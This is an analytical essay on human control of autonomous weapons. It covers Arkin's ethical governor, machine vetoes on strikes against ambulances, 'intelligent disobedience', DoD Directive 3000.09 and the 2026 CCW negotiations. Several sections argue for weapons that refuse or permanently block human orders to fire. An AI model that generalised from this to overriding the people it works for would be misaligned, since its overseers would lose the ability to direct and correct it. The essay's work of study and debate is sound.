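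Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, found a similar pattern in real accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447, where public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

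A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description well. Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking whenever Uber's computer was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the woman in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, since the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. But people are bad at watching for rare failures, and she was doing that job alone in a car that nearly always drove itself.

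Elish's cases illustrate how this happens but not how common it is. With the 737 MAX, for instance, blame moved from the pilots to Boeing as investigators learned more. Still, her argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a government says that a person approves every shot. If that person has only four seconds to decide using a screen, the rule may prevent few mistakes but will provide somebody to blame for them.

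### Tracking and tracing

If pressing a button isn't enough for control, something else has to be. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

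- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, the system would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

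Neither condition requires anybody to approve each action. A Phalanx in the open sea can meet both. Its captain wants it to destroy missiles and spare everything else, the gun's criteria separate the two fairly well there, and the captain knows what it will do. The battery that shot down the Tornado failed on tracking, because the coalition had reason to fire only at Iraqi weapons and the computer's criteria matched a descending British jet. It also did badly on tracing, because the crew had never learned how often the computer misclassified aircraft and the people who knew weren't in the cabin. By this account, a gun that fires by itself can be under better human control than a missile that a person launches.

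This account explains the Patriot case better than a rule about who presses the button, but it is harder to apply. Both conditions come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how far they must be met for control to be meaningful. An inspector could check whether a weapon has a working veto. Checking whether the weapon responds to the right reasons would be much harder, because it would have to be tested in situations its designers may not have imagined. People can also disagree about whose reasons count. For example, a weapon could exactly follow the wishes of a commander who wants it to fire at every adult man in a district.

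Restricting where the weapon operates is a more modest way to meet the tracking condition. Burri (2018), quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, argued that a weapon need not be capable of sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. Sparrow himself had moved some way towards this view in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he accepted that autonomous targeting could be ethical in some tightly constrained roles, though probably not against infantry in cities.

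At sea, a commander could meet Burri's requirements by pointing to a target's speed and height and an empty stretch of water. In a town, the commander would need a signal that reliably distinguished fighters from everyone else and stopped applying to a fighter as soon as he or she was wounded or tried to surrender.

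## May a weapon refuse a human order to fire?

Commanders can seldom find a signal that reliably identifies fighters in a town. People and places that nobody may attack are easier to identify, for example by a red cross on an ambulance or the coordinates of a hospital. A weapon that recognised one of these signals could refuse a human order to fire. Such a refusal is a machine veto, and if nobody can override it, it is equivalent to an Airbus hard limit.

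### Guns that can't shoot their own ship

Navies have long used simple devices that can override a gunner. A gun on a ship's deck can turn far enough to hit the ship's own mast or bridge, so navies fit it with a firing cut-out. In older mounts, a shaped cam moves with the gun and opens a switch in the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at part of the ship, so the gun doesn't fire even if the gunner pulls the trigger.

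Nobody objects to blocking a gun from firing at the bridge, because the bridge's position is fixed and known, and no gunner has a good reason to shoot it. The only drawback is a blind arc in which that gun cannot fire at an approaching attacker.

Designers can also add an interlock that stops a missile system from firing at an aircraft labelled as friendly until somebody changes the label. This is less dependable, because the label may be wrong. An interlock wouldn't have saved the Tornado in 2003, because its transponder never answered the Patriot battery. It might have saved Iran Air 655, which was sending a civilian code, if it had stopped the *Vincennes* from firing at any aircraft that sent one. But a fighter can send a civilian code too, and a captain who couldn't override the interlock would have been unable to fire missiles at it.

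### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could behave better in war than soldiers do, designed a much more ambitious veto. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It is a piece of software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapons themselves, and it works like this:

1. Before the mission, people write constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations come from the mission's orders, such as an instruction to destroy enemy convoys in a certain area.
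2. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor turns maps and sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. If the robot hasn't identified the target with enough certainty, or if any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
4. If no obligation applies, it suppresses the attack as well.
5. Otherwise, it searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians. If it finds none, it suppresses the attack.
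6. If the attack passes every check, the governor sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true.

Arkin's team tried this in simulation. One scenario recreated a 2006 event in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters, but the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which it treated as protected cultural property. In another scenario, an enemy convoy was stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but would probably kill anyone in the taxi.

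The taxi example shows that, besides refusing to fire, the governor determines how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given target. It does this using a table that somebody filled in beforehand, and the prototype's values were invented. The simulations tested only the logic. Arkin assumed that robots would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in combat, which is the hardest part of the problem.

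### Two keys to fire, one to stop

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), a human can overrule the governor to stop an attack or to force one, but stopping is much easier. One operator can stop the robot from firing immediately, without reading or explaining anything. To make it fire against a prohibition, two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message. The screen displays an explanation of every rule the attack would break, and the operator must tick off each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the message to the lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

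An override effectively changes the robot from an autonomous weapon to one its operators control directly, and they accept full responsibility for what it does. Arkin and colleagues based the case for allowing an override on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a commander might have to break the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent. But they also thought it might be wiser to leave the override out, so that the system could only "err on the side of not firing".

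In their design, an override meant to stop the robot from firing can later let it fire. The design combines the governor's decision with the operator's override through an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot from firing. A bus then drives into view, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the operator's override is still set, it reverses that decision too, and the robot can fire. The two-key rule may not prevent this, because the operator needed only one key to set the override. A better stop command would always produce "do not fire", whatever the governor decided. A Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 after a similar confusion, when an order to ready the launchers also let them fire.

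### Protected signs and places

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian defence researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed a more limited veto. The weapon would abort an ordered strike only if it unexpectedly detected a protected sign, a protected place or somebody surrendering. People would still choose targets and order attacks, and the weapon wouldn't have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Galliott and Scholz called this "minimally-just" artificial intelligence. They thought Arkin's governor was more likely to introduce fatal errors of its own because it has to reason about everything that is permissible.

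Part of their proposal needs no artificial intelligence. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. According to the US military's investigation, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before they opened fire. The headquarters had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. A computer could have checked the coordinates against the list in a fraction of a second and locked the guns.

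A camera that looks for protected signs might not have helped, because the investigators found that the hospital had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which compares Kunduz with Arkin's cemetery, notes that a ban on firing at such signs depends on sensors that can spot and identify them. Stored coordinates are more reliable for buildings but no use for vehicles.

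### A red crescent on the roof

Suppose an officer has watched fighters load rockets into a grey van. The van passes behind some buildings, and the officer orders a drone to destroy it when it comes out. As the drone lines up its shot, its software identifies a marking on the roof as a red crescent. The drone may be aiming at a different van, which is an ambulance. The fighters may have painted the crescent on their van. Or the software may have misread an advertisement.

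The drone's designers could have given it a warning that the officer can ignore, a refusal that a second person can lift, or a refusal with no appeal. To compare these options, suppose officers order 1,000 strikes on vehicles, and 10 of the vehicles turn out to be ambulances. The software flags nine of the ambulances, but also flags 15 lawful targets by mistake because it detects protected signs that aren't there. Officers who are only warned cancel half of the flagged strikes on ambulances and a tenth of those on lawful targets. A second person with time to study the pictures judges 80 per cent of refusals correctly, both for ambulances and for lawful targets.

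| Arrangement | Ambulances struck | Lawful targets spared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No veto or warning | 10 | 0 |
| Warning only | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal that a second person can lift | 2.8 | 3 |
| Refusal with no appeal | 1 | 15 |

On these invented figures, a refusal with no appeal saves 1.8 more ambulances than one that a second person can lift, but it also spares 12 more lawful targets. The refusal with no appeal is better only if striking an ambulance is more than about 6.7 times as bad as sparing a lawful target. That could easily be true if the army can find the target again the next day, but may not be if the target is about to fire its rockets.

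The second person must also judge whether each refusal is right. If they lift 90 per cent of refusals whether or not the software is right, the drone strikes 9.1 ambulances, nearly as many as it would with no veto. The operator's immediate superior, whom Arkin and colleagues suggested for this role, may have ordered the strike. Someone outside that chain of command who has a map of where the ambulances are would be a better choice.

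An appeal also takes time. A drone can circle for several minutes while somebody looks at the picture. But if a missile flying at 250 metres per second first recognises the sign from 1,500 metres away, it has six seconds before impact. Nobody could read an explanation and collect two approvals in that time, so the missile's refusal would be final for that shot even if the rules allowed an appeal.

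### Copied signs

The most obvious objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their own vehicles to protect them. If they did this to 100 of the vehicles in the example, and the software recognised 90 per cent of the crosses, a refusal with no appeal would spare roughly 90 additional lawful targets. If the refusal could be appealed to a second person who is right 80 per cent of the time, it would spare about 18.

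Galliott and Scholz replied that misusing the sign to escape an attack is already illegal, and that armies could detect fakes by checking with the Red Cross where its vehicles and buildings are. Their better answer is that the weapon responds only to unexpected signs. If commanders already know that the enemy is using a marked van, they can decide whether to attack it before launch, and the weapon won't abort when it detects the marking. Under the Geneva Conventions, they would normally still have to give a warning, and time to heed it, before attacking a misused ambulance.

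This answer lets whoever enters the target data switch off the veto for that target by declaring the sign expected. If the commander is wrong about the van, the veto then cannot stop the attack. The two-person rule is therefore more useful when the data is entered than in the last six seconds, and two people can follow it then without hurrying.

An enemy could also alter a sign so that software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz discussed an experiment in which researchers put marks on stop signs that people would take for wear and tear, and software read every one as a 45 mph speed limit. A second team found that software that had to locate the sign in the whole scene, instead of starting from a cropped picture, recognised the same signs every time. In 2018, however, other researchers fooled this second kind of software too. Galliott and Scholz wanted governments to share the code and images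 openly so that anyone could test and improve them. This would also help less wealthy armies, but it would give attackers something to practise on.

### A refusal that kills soldiers

In January 2018 an attacker drove an ambulance full of explosives past a checkpoint in Kabul and killed about 100 people. If soldiers had recognised the danger and ordered a strike, a weapon that refused to fire at ambulances would have protected the bomber.

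One solution is to let people under attack override the refusal themselves, but this exception would also have covered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who believed they were defending themselves. Limiting the veto to weapons that people use at a distance would be safer. Soldiers at the checkpoint would still have rifles that fire when they pull the trigger, while a missile launched from 20 kilometres away would need further checks before it could hit a marked vehicle. The soldiers would still be at risk, since rifles may not stop a heavy truck in time, but the veto would apply where the person firing is least able to see the target.

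Commanders may also object that they can't plan a battle around weapons that might not carry out an order. This is a strong objection if the weapon aborts without reporting it, because troops may walk into fire from a machine-gun post they think a missile has destroyed. A weapon that aborts should therefore report this immediately and give the reason, with a picture if possible. The objection is weaker if the weapon refuses for only a few published reasons. Gunners have long worked with cut-outs, which stop a gun from firing in certain directions, because they know those directions in advance.

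### "The computer didn't object"

A veto could also make people less careful. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of the proposal. An officer who knows that the missile will refuse unlawful targets may check targets less thoroughly and may take the absence of a refusal as approval.

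The software in the example checks only for protected signs, so it would allow a strike on an unmarked bus full of families. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 strikes would hit unmarked civilian vehicles. A veto that officers cannot override would save nine ambulances, but if officers took less care because they relied on it, and hit 30 unmarked vehicles instead of 20, the veto would have made things slightly worse overall. The display should read "no protected sign detected", which is all the software has established, and never "clear to fire".

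A lawful strike may still be a bad idea. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but don't oblige them to. They argue that people's freedom to hold back is essential to keeping war humane, and that autonomous weapons would systematically use as much force as the law allows, even if they followed the law better than soldiers do. This criticism can be made of Arkin's governor. It requires an obligation as well as a permission before the robot fires, but people write the obligations before the mission, so nobody has to decide again when the target turns out to be a frightened 17-year-old. Galliott and Scholz's weapon avoids the problem as long as a person still decides on each strike and feels free not to order it.

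### What a soldier must refuse

Armies already require or allow soldiers to refuse some orders, and Grimal and Pollard compared the national rules in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. American and British forces must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". German soldiers should also not carry out orders that violate human dignity or are of no use for service.

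German and American courts have treated officers' refusals over the Iraq war differently. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a computing project because he thought it might support the war. In 2006 an American lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war was illegal. The American court rejected his argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge.

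Letting a weapon refuse to fire on clearly marked ambulances fits even the narrow American and British rule, since deliberately attacking a working ambulance is a war crime. Soldiers may still hesitate to refuse such an order for fear of a court martial or their comrades' contempt, but software has no such fears. Arkin and colleagues thought a robot should "unequivocally" refuse unethical orders. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59 per cent of respondents to their university's 2007 online survey thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical. But the typical respondent was a well-educated young man who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

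Soldiers also differ in how they respond to an order, which is a safeguard that software lacks. If a general gives 1,000 soldiers a doubtful order, some will refuse, some will ask questions and some will obey. If 1,000 missiles run the same program, they will all obey or all refuse. An enemy who finds a pattern that triggers the refusal can stop all of them from firing.

Grimal and Pollard wanted machines to refuse many orders besides those to attack ambulances. Their proposed system would first authenticate an order, then keep checking whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken every practicable precaution. It would also check the order against treaties and national policy, and look for signs that the person giving it was acting out of revenge or fear. If the order failed these checks, the machine could tell the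 person and allow a similar order, reject the order but allow similar ones later, or reject it and prevent anybody from giving one like it again.

They compared this with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. That system can use a vane to measure the angle of attack, but no instrument can detect whether an officer wants revenge. An angry officer may also order a lawful strike on a rocket launcher that is about to fire. Blocking similar orders in future is the most dangerous of the three responses, because one misread advertisement on a van could stop an officer from attacking any van for the rest of the day.

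### Guide dogs

The idea of "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which refuse an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that most AI systems designed to work with people are too obedient and follow instructions even when this is unsafe. She wants to give them more freedom to disobey, within limits that researchers still have to work out.

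*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The person gives an order, and the machine decides whether to carry it out. Refusing makes sense when the machine has information the person lacks, as the dog does when it sees the car. A drone's camera may show a red crescent that wasn't visible when the officer gave the order. The paper also says that the machine must make its reasons clear to avoid alienating the person it works with, and that it needs some model of what the person knows and intends. The machine should respond differently, for example, if the officer has already seen the red crescent and checked it.

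The comparison with guide dogs fails because the dog protects the person it disobeys, whereas a weapon that refuses to fire on an ambulance protects strangers, sometimes to the officer's disadvantage. Unlike a blind person with a guide dog, the officer therefore has a reason to disable the veto, so an army can't rely on its users' goodwill to keep it working.

### Does restraint escape the objections?

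Most philosophical objections to autonomous weapons concern machines that decide to kill. They largely don't apply to software that can only block a shot at a target a person has already chosen. A person can still make a considered decision before every attack, as Asaro requires, and the officer can still act for the right reasons, as Purves and colleagues require. The software adds a condition for firing, much as a firing cut-out does.

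Letting a weapon refuse an order to fire still raises the objection about responsibility. If a missile mistakes a painted advertisement for a red crescent and spares a van whose rockets then kill six soldiers, their families can ask who decided to spare it. The fighters who fired the rockets are mainly to blame, but the software cancelled a defence that the soldiers' own side had ordered. The officer can't fairly be held responsible for a refusal he couldn't override, but the people who set the threshold can, provided the army has recorded who they were, how often they expected the software to be wrong and why they accepted that risk.

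A veto also doesn't make an autonomous weapon acceptable. Arkin designed his governor for robots that can select and attack targets without a person approving each one. The governor may save a life by suppressing an attack, but if it allows the attack, the robot kills a person whom no human has chosen, and the objections to that apply as fully as they would without the governor.

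## What do current rules say about human authority over weapons?

No treaty specifically bans weapons that kill people whom no human has chosen as targets. The laws of war apply to these weapons as they do to any other, but they don't specify how much of the decision to fire a person must make. The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and more than a hundred states have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014.

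An automatic gun on a crewed warship is a good test of these rules. If the gun has a range of 2 kilometres and a missile approaches at 300 metres per second, the crew has just under seven seconds to intervene.

### The American directive

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to all the American armed forces. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon is operating.

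"Appropriate" judgment doesn't have to mean a decision about each target. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It argues for emphasising the judgment people make when they authorise force, before they deploy the weapon.

The directive is more specific about engineering:

- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
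- It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Clearer controls might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

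Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the forces receive the weapon, the same group must agree again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the setting can restart the process, so a weapon approved for use against tanks in a desert would probably need a new review before use against trucks in a town.

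### Who can skip the review

The ship's gun doesn't need this senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed vehicle or an occupied site by firing at "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The attack must be "time-critical" or a saturation attack, and an attack by an anti-ship missile seven seconds away is time-critical. The gun still has to meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and human judgment.

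But the exemption sets no minimum time for the supervisor to intervene. Just Security describes a supervised weapon as one that can carry out the whole attack while an operator watches and can intervene. A gun whose crew had two seconds to stop it could fit that description as well as one whose crew had seven, provided the stop button worked. The exemption is also meant for fast and crowded attacks, which people are least able to supervise.

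The Department of Defense's 2012 exemption was narrower. It covered the defence of "manned" installations and platforms, and expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without requiring the attack on them to be time-critical. An automatic gun that had never been through senior review could therefore defend an uncrewed boat, supervised by an operator ashore. The usual argument for letting a ship's gun fire by itself, that it saves the crew, does not apply to such a boat.

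The word "materiel" also doesn't exclude equipment with people inside, such as a piloted fighter. The exemption therefore doesn't plainly settle whether a supervised weapon may automatically engage an attacking aircraft with people aboard.

### A revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires a review every year. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

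The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected. This is closer to giving people a veto than to requiring them to approve each shot. A former official who helped write the earlier policies told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. Senator Gallego (2026) was more worried, and asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a hurried revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment.

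The memorandum also directs national-security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, which could affect machine vetoes. This clause should permit a missile that blocks strikes on ambulances if the Pentagon specified that behaviour, but it would not permit a supplier to keep the power to impose such a block later.

Congress may write some of these rules itself. In July a Senate committee's defence bill contained detailed provisions on autonomous weapons, while the House version left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should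 reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. If the directive changes after that, units will already have autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, met formally for 30 days to discuss what a further set of rules might contain. The group had to decide by consensus, and its mandate left open whether the rules would be binding.

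The *Rolling text* of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, a working draft dated 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states "should" ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure the weapon can be deactivated in time.

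The ship's crew could meet most of those limits before any missile appeared by permitting the gun to fire only at fast, low targets near the ship for the next ten minutes. A limit on the number of engagements is harder to meet because a raid of eight missiles needs at least eight. A limit of four would leave half the missiles untouched unless the crew could renew it within seconds.

The draft didn't clearly require a veto. States could provide for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, so a gun that switched itself off after ten minutes might comply even if nobody could stop it sooner. "Timely" is also ambiguous. Seven seconds is probably too short if it means before the gun hits the wrong target, but the ship's gun could easily comply if it means before the gun starts on another target.

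### The text of 4 September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Three statements indicate what happened to the rules on human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft as it stood on 1 September. Another United Nations transcript records what the chair and Türkiye's delegate said on the final evening, shortly before adoption. The chair summarised the finished report at the later meeting. Both transcripts were generated automatically, so they are a guide to the report's meaning but not its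 exact wording.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted text, according to these statements |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that "can" select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Those "capable of" doing so, whatever their intended purpose |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control", suited to the context | "Control and human judgment" |
| Mission parameters | The weapon must not change them significantly by itself | Türkiye read the text as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised |
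| Legal review of weapons | States "should" conduct one | States "must", apparently |
| Deactivation | Recommended, with self-deactivation as an alternative | In the draft on 1 September; neither the chair nor Türkiye mentioned it afterwards |

If the transcripts are right, the group put the word "human" only before "judgment", although Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended putting it before "control" as well. That wording would let a government argue that software may exercise the control.

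The definition covers more weapons than the American review does. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to strike. The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if nobody intends it to work autonomously in any mode. Under the chair's explanation, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, so the Altius would be an autonomous weapon even if its operators never let it attack by itself.

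The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they pick out the group themselves, such as a particular formation. Giving the weapon a category to choose from doesn't count. The ship's gun therefore falls under the definition, because "anything fast and low" is a category. Just Security describes a harder case, in which drones are sent against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Neither the American directive nor the chair's explanation makes clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

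The adopted text almost certainly doesn't require a human decision for each shot. It sets conditions for using weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention, and those conditions would have little purpose if a person had to approve every attack. Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control". No other delegation responded when the chair invited comments, although that doesn't mean they agreed.

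Limits set in advance are the most likely form of human authority in the text. It is less certain whether the text requires a veto, because the rule on deactivation may have been among the late changes. The chair described one requirement for control and judgment, with details of how people exercise them, and another that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

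A captain in the open sea could probably meet that last requirement. In a busy strait, the captain might know that the gun would probably fire at a harmless aircraft if left in automatic mode for two days, but not which aircraft or when. The captain would then have anticipated the effect in one sense but not limited it, and the December draft required both.

### "Develop", not "negotiate"

The experts' text isn't binding. They sent it to the Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. According to A News, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries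 agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Reuters reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The states decide these matters by consensus, so a few opponents could block the rest.

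The United States argues that existing law is enough. It seems to object more to having a treaty than to most of what it would require, because the US directive already requires limits on time and area, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off. A treaty would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to do so within 90 days.

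Russia also sees no need for new restrictions. At the September meeting its delegate called human control important, but wanted each state to decide its form. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent. Russia may already have its own interest in avoiding restrictions. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

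Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. But Austria wanted negotiations based on the agreed elements, and warned that another mandate merely to discuss them would resolve nothing.

The November mandate called for work on an instrument, which supporters of a treaty wanted, without the commitment to make it binding that opponents wanted to avoid. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

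### A ban on targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the eventual treaty to go further than the experts' text. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missiles. That would rule out attacking a house or a van that is a lawful target only because of how someone is using it. The ICRC also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to A News.

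These two proposals would let the ship's gun fire at missiles without a human decision for each shot. They would prohibit an autonomous drone from hunting fighters in a town, or from attacking a van because the drone had detected people loading rockets into it. A person could still order a strike on the van.

They would give less protection to people in aircraft. A fighter is military by nature, and a weapon that fires at one is aiming at a machine, so the ban on targeting people "directly" might not protect the pilot. The ban also would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile.

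The restriction to objects that are military by nature could also stop the gun from firing automatically at a civilian speedboat packed with explosives. The crew would have to decide whether to fire, but at 40 knots the boat would take more than a minute and a half to cover the same 2 kilometres.
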